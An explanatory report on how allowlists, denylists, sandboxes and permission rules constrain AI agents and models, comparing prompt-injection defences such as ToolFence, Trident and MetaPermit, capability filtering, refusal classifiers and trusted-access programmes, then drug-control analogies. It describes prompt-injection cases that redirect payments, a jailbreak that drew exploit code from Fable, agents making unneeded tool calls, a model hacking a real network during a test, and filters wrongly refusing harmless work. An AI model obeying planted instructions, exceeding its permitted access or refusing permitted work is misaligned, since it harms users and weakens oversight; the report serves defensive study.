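The settings for Anthropic's Claude Code can hold three kinds of rules. An allow rule lets a matching call run, an ask rule pauses it until a person decides, and a deny rule blocks it. Several rules may match the same call, so the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Specific rules get no priority over general ones. If a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks that command.

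Suppose a developer allows the project's tests and every git command, requires a prompt for `git push`, and denies `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights.

| Command the agent proposes | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow | Runs |
| `git push` | Allow and ask | Asks |
| `npm test && sudo reboot` | Allow for the first half, deny for the second | Refuses |
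| `npm install` | None | The permission mode decides |

Manual mode refers the last command to a person, auto mode refers it to the classifier, and `dontAsk` mode refuses it. As the third row shows, a combined command can run only if every part has permission, and a ban on any one part blocks the whole command. If Claude Code can't split a command into its parts, it doesn't treat the command as harmless.

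Users also add to the allowlist as they work. When a prompt appears for a shell command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. Building the list this way takes little work, because the user only considers commands that the agent tries to run. However, a hasty approval can add a permanent entry.

Claude Code takes rules from administrators, individual users and projects, and a deny rule from any of these sources overrides an allow rule from any other. If somebody downloads a project that contains rules, Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules until the user says they trust the folder, but it applies the deny rules immediately, since those can only restrict the agent. However, an add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block. By default, mods can't do this on a machine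 with settings managed by an organisation.

Claude Code enforces these rules outside the model, so a written instruction such as "never push to the server" may change what the model tries to do but not what the software permits.

### Rules and sandboxes

A permission rule applies to the call that an agent proposes. It has much less control over what a program does once it is running. A sandbox controls this by having the operating system limit the files and network addresses that a command can reach. The limits also apply to any other program that the command starts. UT Austin's slides describe the sandbox as determining what an agent can touch, and permission rules as determining when it must ask. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a setting for each. By default, Codex can write only in its workspace, and its commands have no network access. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it is off by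 default.

Sandboxes matter most to anyone relying on a denylist of commands. An agent can often write the same action in more than one way, so Anthropic warns that banning a command isn't a security boundary. A sandbox without internet access prevents uploads however the agent writes the command.

The folders and web domains that a sandbox permits are an allowlist, and they can block useful work. Software installations fail when Codex has no network access, so the UT Austin course has its students turn that access on. The installations then work, but the sandbox no longer blocks network access.

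Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start, but not other tools, such as one that sends email through a company's mail service. Of the two controls, only permission rules apply to those tools, so a developer needs both.

A boundary described in the instructions also has to exist in the system itself. Suppose testers tell a model that its hacking exercise is simulated, but a setup mistake has left the machine connected to the internet. If the model relies on what the testers said, it may break into a real company's computers while trying to complete the exercise.

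A more careful model might detect signs that the target is real and stop, but a closed network would prevent the break-in even if the model kept going. Testers can check for this kind of mistake beforehand. For example, students on the UT Austin course ask Codex to write a file outside its permitted folders, refuse the approval prompt, and confirm that no file has appeared.

### The right tool and the wrong recipient

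An agent that pays bills needs a payment tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of `send_money`, which takes a recipient and an amount. An allowlist that names only the tool lets the agent pay any amount to anyone.

An attacker can hide instructions in an email, a web page or any other text that an AI agent reads. This is called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, but hidden instructions cause it to pay Mallory instead. The agent calls the same tool with the same amount, so neither an allowlist of tools nor a spending cap would stop the payment.

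ToolFence therefore lists the arguments along with the tool. For this request, the entry permits one payment of exactly $100 to BillPay. If the user says where to find a value instead of giving it, such as a recipient named in a particular bill, the entry requires that value to match what the agent read in that file. Arguments that don't matter for security, such as the wording of a note, can take any value.

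Li and colleagues tested the effect of the argument checks by removing them. With the model Llama 3.3 70B on the Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The checks barely reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, which was 45.0% without them and 44.3% with them.

In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can name a particular value for many of a tool's arguments, but an allow rule can't, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. For example, a call with the right amount may still have the wrong recipient. Anthropic also says that restricting a shell command's arguments by matching the command's text is fragile.

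### A new list for every task

An entry such as "BillPay, $100, once" is right for only one request, so nobody can write it into an agent's settings in advance. A phone app's developer chooses which permissions the app requests. This works because most apps do a fixed set of jobs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has neither an app developer nor a fixed job. Their example is the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", where GitLab is a site on which programmers track problems. The right allowlist would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to comment, so the list should no longer allow it to.

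Users could write these lists themselves, but that would take longer than posting the comment. Several research groups have tried having a language model write the lists.

In ToolFence, a model writes the allowlist entries before the agent starts. This model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, so a planted message can't influence it. Ordinary code then checks every call against the entries. If the agent needs something that no entry covers, a second model reviews the proposal and can add an entry for the current task.

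*Trident* (2026) describes a system in which a human administrator writes a root policy for all tasks, which might allow payments of at most $5,000 to vendors already on file. A model then writes a narrower policy for each task, again without seeing any untrusted text. Code refuses any call that breaks the root policy. If a call breaks only the narrower policy, the user usually has to decide whether to allow it.

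Suppose an agent's task is to handle a caterer's email, and an attacker has added a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. Trident takes the account number from the company's vendor records, so the agent can't pay the new account. But the amount comes from the email, so a false invoice could still cost the company up to $5,000, though the money would go to a vendor already in its records.

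Trident also keeps the email's text away from the model that plans the work. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and answers questions by choosing from a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among three vendors carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the administrator limits the total to *b* bits, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ courses of action. *Trident* proves this bound, but the bound is loose at realistic settings. In the harder of the two test sets, the median run used at least 24 bits, which allows nearly 17 million courses of action. The limit had no effect in the main experiments, so the protection there came from the policies, the user's review and hiding the email's text from the planning model.

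Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, don't write a new policy for each task. The designer writes one short set of rules, and a model answers five multiple-choice questions about every proposed call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action do irreversible harm or reveal private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Do the arguments follow from the request?

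Code applies the rules to the answers and refuses any combination that no rule covers. These are class rules because they permit actions by their shared features instead of by name. If a user asks for a refund to Bob but a planted note redirects it to Eve, the last answer should be no. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try again with Bob.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

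The table gives results under attack, first without each system and then with it. The Trident results apply to a careless user who approves every request. The MetaPermit rows combine the results that Ma and colleagues report for separate groups of tasks.

| System | Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 55.2% → 62.1% | 21.2% → 0% |
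| ToolFence | AgentLAB | Qwen3-max | 35.1% → 50.3% | 76.3% → 29.4% |
| MetaPermit | AgentDojo | Qwen3-235B | 65% → 71% | 21% → 0% |
| MetaPermit | AgentDyn | Qwen3-235B | 58% → 14% | 35% → 0% |
| Trident | AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 56.9% → 64.0% | 34.1% → 0.1% |
| Trident | ReplanInject | GPT-4.1 | 20.2% → 54.2% | 68.1% → 4.1% |

AgentDojo consists of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions. All three systems stopped nearly every attack on it, and the agents completed more tasks than they did without a defence, probably because an agent that follows a planted instruction often fails to finish the user's job. Readers can't use the rows to rank the systems, because the models and attacks differ. The attacks are also fairly weak by now. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, resisted all of them without any defence. The Trident researchers deliberately left out the latest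 models because developers train them to resist such attacks.

The other benchmarks are harder. AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps, so that a harmful action can look like a necessary part of the job, and ToolFence still let 29% of these attacks through. AgentDyn includes instructions from third parties that the agent should follow. MetaPermit stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only a quarter as many tasks as it did without protection. With another model, MiniMax-M2.7, the completion rate fell from 47% to 28%.

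A defence can also make an agent complete fewer tasks when nobody is attacking it. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence lowered task completion from 66.3% to 64.3%. Trident lowered it from 82.5% to 68.0% with GPT-4.1. On ReplanInject, where the right actions usually depend on an email or document the agent has to read first, the agent with Trident completed 60.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with about 86% for the undefended agent.

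Fixing the whole plan before the agent reads anything blocks far more. *Trident* also tested CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model writes a complete program from the user's request and a policy refuses calls that depend on untrusted data. With GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL finished the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, nearly half of the total, the policy wrongly refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker.

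In ToolFence, a quick way to request additions to the list during the task recovered a lot of useful work with very little extra risk. When Li and colleagues switched off ToolFence's second model, so that the first list was final, task completion in the Llama test fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence (40.1%). The attack success rate fell only slightly, from 5.1% to 4.8%.

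For some requests, no list can protect the agent. If a user tells an agent to do whatever Jane's email says, an instruction planted in that email looks just like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow. For requests like this, 14% to 28% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user approved everything.

Using a model to apply the rules also makes decisions less predictable. Ma and colleagues ran MetaPermit 20 times on each of 50 calls, with identical inputs each time. It reached the same final decision every time for only 42% of the calls. A model that simply answered "allow" or "deny" was consistent for 32%.

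Writing the lists is cheap. A ReplanInject run cost 10 to 24 cents with Trident, depending on the model, and 0.5 to 4.5 cents without it. The cost with Trident includes writing a policy for the task. By comparison, the Korean province budgeted about $2,500 for each pesticide it tested. The administrator may not have to do much work either. When the researchers replaced their handwritten root policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and restricted all writing, GPT-4.1 completed 52.5% of tasks under attack instead of 54.2%. With a user who approved everything, the attack success rate rose from 4.1% to 5.8%.

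### Lists that are too long

An agent can use permissions that a task doesn't call for even when nobody is attacking it. For example, a banking agent asked for a customer's balance may also look up their transactions and cards. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, gave seven models 720 such requests, each with six tools available, and compared the tools they called with the fewest needed. On average, the models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. When the wording was vague, they called about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed.

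Giving the models an exact list of the tools they needed almost eliminated unnecessary tool calls without hurting task performance. When Zhang and colleagues added unneeded tools to the list, the models made more unnecessary calls, roughly in proportion to the additions. These lists were only unenforced text in the prompt. Enforcing them would have blocked calls to unlisted tools, but not calls to unnecessary tools on the list.

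Cutting the list to the bare minimum would also block some calls that people want. People judged 340 of the unnecessary calls and said 71% were unwanted and 12% were wanted. For vague requests, the wanted share was 16%. For example, someone who asks how their finances look may well want more than a balance.

The models exposed about 9% more private information than before when they were asked only to give a reason for each planned tool call. When they also had to remove the calls they couldn't justify, exposure fell by 43%, but they missed more of the tools they needed.

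### Twenty tools, 190 pairs

Even an exact list can be dangerous if someone reviews its entries one at a time, because permissions that are reasonable separately can together allow a leak, as with the agent that could read customer records and send email. A set of *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At a minute each, a reviewer would need about three hours for the pairs and another 19 for the triples. Forty tools would make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

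The order of calls also matters. An agent that reads the records before sending an email can leak their contents, which usually can't happen if the email is sent first. Repeated calls can also add up, like the shop's $50 refunds. Trident's policies address both problems by tracking earlier calls. For example, they can permit a payment only after a lookup in the vendor records, and then only once.

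Li and colleagues measured how much such conditions add, using 285 calls that the agent had no authority to make. Checking only the tool's name stopped 31 of them, and checking where the arguments came from stopped another 23. Requiring each call to come at the right stage of the task stopped 113 more, and limiting the number of uses stopped another 113. All 227 legitimate calls passed. The researchers had added many of the wrongly timed and repeated calls themselves, so the numbers stopped don't show how common each problem is in practice.

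The five remaining bad calls all came from one task, in which the user's own request included the attacker's account and described it as belonging to a "new landlord". ToolFence could not detect this because it treats the user's request as the source of authority.

Combinations of allowed actions are harder to see when they span several agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) describes a company in which one agent writes evidence for a review and another reads it before deciding whether to grant access. If the first agent is the one requesting access, it can influence the decision about its own request, even though neither agent's allowlist looks wrong by itself.

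Parisel starts by measuring how far apart two permissions are in the company's structure:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, *F* is 1.75 for the most sensitive pairs. The distance between two such resources is about 0.05 if both are in Finance, 0.22 if one is in Finance and the other in Engineering (both part of Operations), and 0.88 if one is in Operations and the other is on the corporate side.

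The method then links one agent to another if their permissions span at least a distance the company has chosen, and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages. Following these links shows what each agent could reach through the others. The company has to approve every link, which amounts to an allowlist of pairs of agents. The company must also remove any chain of links that lets an agent influence decisions about its own access, or that connects areas the company wants to keep separate.

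A computer can do the comparisons quickly, but people still have to map the company's resources, label the sensitive ones and decide which areas must stay apart, which could be a large job. Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company and doesn't test it on a real one. The method also counts a link as dangerous if harm could travel along it, even if it never does, so a cautious company might block a lot of useful cooperation between agents.

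### What approval prompts add

Letting an agent ask a person for approval can make an overly strict list usable. *Trident* also tested FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planning model and blocks calls that depend on it. On ReplanInject, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with FIDES completed 3.3% of tasks under attack, and no attack succeeded. When it could ask for approval and the user always agreed, it completed 75.2% of tasks, and 6.0% of attacks succeeded. The undefended agent did worse on both measures, completing 58.9% of tasks and letting 12.9% of attacks through.

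How much safety an approval prompt adds depends on whether the user reads it. *Trident* calculates its results for two imaginary users, one who approves everything and one who rejects every request that shows the attacker's call. With GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject, 4.1% of attacks get past the first user and none get past the second. Evidence suggests that real users are closer to the first. Claude Code's users approve nearly all their prompts, and Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous ones. If Trident's users also missed 86%, about 3.5% of attacks would succeed.

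The testers also missed more of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts in a session. Trident prompts the user fairly rarely, about once per attacked run on ReplanInject and once every two runs on AgentDojo. It also labels the parts of a request that came from untrusted text. Both might help people stay alert, but nobody has tested Trident's prompts on real users.

Even in the attacked ReplanInject runs, only 6% to 9% of Trident's requests showed the attacker's call. The share would be far lower in ordinary work, where attacks are rare, so a user who approves nearly everything is usually right and gets little practice at refusing requests.

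A sandbox reduces the number of prompts because it limits the damage a command can do. By default, Claude Code runs sandboxed shell commands without a prompt, though rules that require one for a particular command, such as `git push`, still apply. An automatic reviewer can handle many of the remaining prompts. Anthropic's classifier doesn't get tired, and it caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

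Some calls should be refused without asking the user. Trident refuses payments to unknown accounts, so an attacker can't rely on a tired user to approve one. A prompt that the user always approves probably shouldn't exist either. The UT Austin slides advise students to "fix the rule, not the habit", adding an allow rule only when a prompt annoys them and they can say why skipping it is safe.

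## Limits on a general model's capabilities and on who may use them

Limiting a general model to approved capabilities is much harder than limiting an agent to approved tools. A developer can limit an agent to twenty listed tools, but nobody has a comparable list of what the model behind the agent can do. The model may draft contracts, explain blood tests and find security flaws, and its developer didn't add these abilities one at a time.

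### Abilities that arrive together

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot traced the ability to security material scattered through general training data and to security exercises among the hundreds of kinds of training task. Training a model to program well will probably also make it able to hack, since both skills depend on understanding how code fails.

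Other abilities become known only when somebody tests for them. Anthropic had its models predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is a step in designing gene therapies. It hadn't explicitly trained them to do this, but the Mythos models did better than specialised protein models. An allowlist written before that test would have left the ability out without blocking it. Software can refuse an unlisted tool because every tool call can be checked, but developers have no way to turn off every unlisted ability inside a model.

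Even a complete list of abilities wouldn't separate the safe ones from the dangerous ones, because the skill that helps design a gene therapy could also help design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the snake venom components that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Researchers who make live vaccines likewise have to grow the germ they want to protect people against.

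Developers therefore mostly use denylists of dangerous subjects.

### Leaving subjects out of the training data

Developers can apply a denylist to training data by removing material on a dangerous subject before they train the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for documents related to biological threats. Training collections contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to check. The filter therefore combines simple rules with a classifier trained on documents that experts had labelled. These included ordinary biology documents, to make the filter less likely to remove harmless ones.

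Moonshot did something similar before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro. It removed security-related data but kept general coding tasks, and for comparison it trained a version with the security data included. In its test, an agent tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the agent chooses. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

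| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the uncut version scored 57 points higher than K3, and the cuts erased only about a sixth of that gain. One likely reason is that both versions kept the general coding data. K3.1 Pro also starts from the same base model as K3, and Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, so the cuts presumably didn't remove what the base model had already learned.

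Moonshot's stated aim for the cuts was to keep freely available weights from advancing the frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and by Moonshot's figures the released model meets that aim. Moonshot didn't say that the cuts made the model harmless, and 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download and run without supervision.

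Someone who has a model's weights can also train it on the subject that was left out. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viral genomes from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that further training on those genomes improved some of the abilities that could be misused. The paper also trains protein models of several sizes on filtered data and measures how much computing power it takes to recover the lost ability. This measures protection better than a test score on release day, because the computing power an attacker needs matters more than what the unmodified model can do.

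Rathi and Radford (2026), whose results the protein paper summarises, found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. This result is encouraging, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion, more than 1,500 times as many.

When a developer removes a subject from the training data, honest users lose the model's help with it too. A volunteer who checks old software for flaws gets the same weakened model as a criminal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the full model from scratch, because it could train the filtered one on the missing material fairly efficiently, though an outsider would still find this expensive.

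### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. This creates a denylist inside the model, but nobody can read it, because the model generalises from the developer's examples to a class of requests whose limits are never written down. The model keeps the ability to fulfil those requests, so a user may still get it to comply by rewording them. A technique for getting past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

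The training sometimes fails even on plain requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's earlier model for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

Refusals also make a model's abilities harder to measure. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because developers have added safeguards that make them refuse the tasks. A regulator who saw only the scores might think the newer model knew less. The tests include troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which honest scientists do routinely, so outside a test some of these refusals would wrongly block them.

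### One model behind two sets of filters

A classifier separate from the model can check requests and answers. It is also a denylist, but the developer can change it without retraining the model. Wrongful blocks are a serious problem for such filters because harmful requests are rare. At one setting, the filter in *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) caught 60% of harmful requests and blocked 6.7% of harmless ones, and a stricter setting blocked more harmless ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 biology requests is harmful (an invented figure). Out of 100,000 requests, the filter would block 60 of the 100 harmful ones and about 6,700 harmless ones, or more than 110 harmless requests for each harmful one.

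The classifier in Claude Code wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless tool calls, but its task is easier than a biology filter's. It can compare the agent's action with the user's own messages, while a biology filter has to infer what a stranger intends to do with an answer.

Filters of this kind are the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. Vetted Mythos users get the full model in their own field, without this rerouting.

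Rerouting makes a wrongful block less harmful to the user. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to the user as Fable's, the user loses a fifth of the answer's value instead of all of it. But rerouting is only as safe as the weaker model, because attackers can still use that model. Rerouting can also confuse research results, since two models may answer different parts of the same project. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises scientists to record the exact model and every switch.

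The filters were hard to get past in early tests. One outside group tried harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of them. However, the group sent only single messages, and an attacker can try a long conversation. Outsiders in a reward programme also spent more than 1,000 hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. UK AISI made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

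Anthropic achieved this partly by deliberately blocking many harmless requests, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

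At launch, Fable's filters sent requests to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure doesn't measure how often the filters were wrong, because it includes sessions where they were right and averages over people who never mention biology. Fable initially rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have been rerouted constantly, while a lawyer might never have been.

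Anthropic has moved the boundary several times since.

| Version | Change to the filters | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relaunched 1 July 2026 | Added a classifier for one reported jailbreak | More interruptions in routine coding |
| Fable 5, from 7 August 2026 | Narrowed the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted in tests |
| Fable 5.1 | Allowed searches for software flaws, but not exploits | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

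### What the June filter blocked

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government restricted access to the models in response to a report of this technique. Anthropic then trained a new classifier in June that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch that coding was more restricted and that Fable wouldn't answer basic biology questions. Programmers whose requests were rerouted could still get help from Opus 4.8, but they had chosen Fable because it was more capable.

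The benefit was probably small, because an attacker could have used a weaker model instead. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* adds that the classifier detects the request but leaves the ability in the model, and does not address techniques that nobody has found yet.

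Scores for the next versions give a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance for honest users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its filters switched on. When a cybersecurity task triggered the filters, Opus 4.8 usually finished it. Fable's score is about 8% lower than Mythos's, although some of the gap may be due to chance and the test isn't a sample of ordinary office work.

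Anthropic improved the biology filter by spending several weeks describing harmless uses in more detail. It rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable became more useful for questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but it still rerouted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It started with a crude rule that covered a whole class of questions, so programmers and lawyers could use Fable while biologists waited for a better filter.

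Users could see these blocks, but at launch Fable also had hidden limits on requests about building powerful AI models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the safeguards would make the model less effective, for example by changing the prompt, without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even if that figure is right, hiding a block removes the main advantage Saltzer and Schroeder saw in wrongful refusals, which is that people notice them and complain. A researcher who gets a poor answer may conclude that the model is bad at the subject.

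### Products that do one job

A developer can get closer to a real allowlist by building a narrow product around a general model. Claude Security, for example, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, which most customers can't use directly. Because the product permits only one kind of task, Anthropic doesn't have to sort every question customers might ask the full model. Anthropic still has to consider whose code the customer is scanning, because a list of flaws would also help someone who had stolen the code.

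Another option is to train a model on only one subject. A model trained only on protein sequences can't write a fraudulent email. But one subject can still have good and bad uses, which is why researchers filter the data for protein models too. A narrow model may also be worse at the tasks it was built for. In Anthropic's virus-shell test, the general models outperformed the specialised ones.

A narrow assistant is a good choice for many businesses. A shop's assistant that answers only questions about orders and refunds will refuse nearly all other questions, but a customer who wants help with chemistry can ask another model. The same restriction would defeat the purpose of a general assistant.

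### Approving people instead

A filter based only on a question's wording cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question. Trusted access, the allowlist of users, addresses this by checking the person instead of the question.

Vetting users lowers *p*, the probability that a request is harmful, although the answers remain just as dangerous if misused. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a harmless answer is worth 5 and a harmful one does 1,000 of damage. Under the earlier formula, a ban is then better than permission once *p* passes about 0.5%. If 1% of the public's requests for advanced virology are harmful, the developer should refuse them all unless it has a better way to review them. If only 0.01% of requests from vetted laboratories are harmful, the expected harm per request is 0.1 and the expected value is almost 5, so the developer should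 answer those requests.

The laboratories choose mainly organisations:

- Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial firms, and Anthropic said in June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.
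- Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications from people doing defensive security work. When Fable 5.1 came out, the programme covered some weaker models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos.
- Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which IntuitionLabs describes as invitation-only, gives biologists a version of Mythos 5.1 suited to professional research. The safeguards for other subjects stay on.
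- OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before admitting them.

About 200 organisations is a small number compared with all those that write software or study biology. The criteria favour large institutions that can show a contract, a security department and a biosafety committee. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may do equally useful work but will find that harder to prove. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes. Anthropic also restricted access by location, offering Mythos 5.1 at launch only to American organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government.

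Users are still much easier to list than capabilities. A laboratory has a name, an address and a record that a reviewer can check, and rewording its questions doesn't change its identity. Applicants can also supply most of the evidence, as chemical companies do for the EU's register. If an approved user misuses the model, the developer can close the account without affecting other users. Rejected applicants usually know they were rejected, so they can complain or apply again.

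However, the list works only if the developer can tell who is using an account. A developer that approves a university hasn't vetted each of its students, and a thief can steal a password. Anthropic says that companies copying its models often use thousands of fake accounts. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

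## How each kind of list is evaded: drugs, chemicals, food ingredients and chips

People evade a denylist by switching to something similar that isn't on it. Under an allowlist the substitute is illegal too, so they look for an exemption or rely on an old entry that nobody checked. The evidence is fullest for recreational drugs, because governments have tried nearly every kind of rule on them.

### Fifty new drugs a year

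At the end of 2025 the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances, most of which imitate older drugs such as cannabis, amphetamine or heroin. Fifty of them, about one a week, first appeared in Europe that year, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026*. The UN's drugs office has counted 1,446 worldwide since 2008, a figure cited in *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene*.

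HHC, a modified form of the active ingredient in cannabis, went on sale in Europe in 2022 as a legal alternative to cannabis. By the time HHC came under international control in December 2025, European laboratories had identified 40 drugs of the same general type, and sellers were already offering some of them, such as HHC acetate, as replacements.

Only a few of these drugs sell in large amounts. Around 400 different ones were seized in 2024, but five made up almost 90% of the 55 tonnes that EU authorities reported. A denylist of those five would have covered most of that year's trade by weight. But the EU didn't control two of them, the stimulants 2-MMC and NEP, until January 2026, which gave sellers at least a year to prepare substitutes. Weight is also a poor guide to danger, since some of the new opioids are hundreds of times as potent as heroin.

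### "Substantially similar"

In 1986 the US Congress tried to cover substitutes before anyone invented them. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, sets out how the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act works. A court can treat an unlisted drug as if it were on the strictest schedule when three things are true:

- the seller intends people to consume it
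- its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug
- its effect is also substantially similar or stronger, or the seller claims or intends that it will be

Under this law, a chemist can't avoid a ban just by slightly changing a drug's molecule. But nobody can look up whether a new drug is illegal, because that depends on how a jury judges its structure.

Defendants have argued that the law's wording is too vague to be constitutional. In *United States v. Roberts* (FindLaw), the drug was 1,4-butanediol, which differs by two atoms from the banned drug GHB and turns into GHB in the body. The trial judge agreed that the law was too vague for this substance, but the appeals court reversed. In another case on FindLaw, an appeals court rejected the same argument about the stimulant α-PVP.

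So the law has survived, but it is awkward to use. Brisson (2020) complains in *Ending the Creation of "Legal" Synthetic Drugs* that jurors have to decide a question of chemistry after listening to experts who disagree. NACDL, a defence lawyers' association, argued in its brief, *McFadden v. United States* (2015), that courts in different parts of the country were applying markedly different tests of similarity. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the substance was regulated under one of the two drug laws, according to SCOTUSblog's *McFadden v. United States*. Each conviction settles only one case, so another jury can reach the opposite conclusion about the same drug.

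### Banning fentanyl's relatives

Fentanyl is a strong painkiller, and chemists can make thousands of variants of it. Before 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) named the illegal variants individually. Even a temporary listing typically took more than a year, while new variants kept appearing. In February 2018 the agency switched to a class rule that banned every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five specified changes to the molecule. A chemist can check whether a new drug fits that definition without needing a jury to decide. Congress made the rule permanent in 2025.

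In the two years before the DEA's class-wide order, American laboratories reported 7,058 samples of fentanyl variants that were not listed by name. In the two years after it, they reported 787. The DEA attributed part of the drop to the order, but it had also listed 11 variants by name shortly before the order, and the 787 excludes them. GAO counted 5,065 reports of those 11. Including them raises the later total to 5,852, a fall of only about 17%, so much of the apparent drop came from counting those variants separately.

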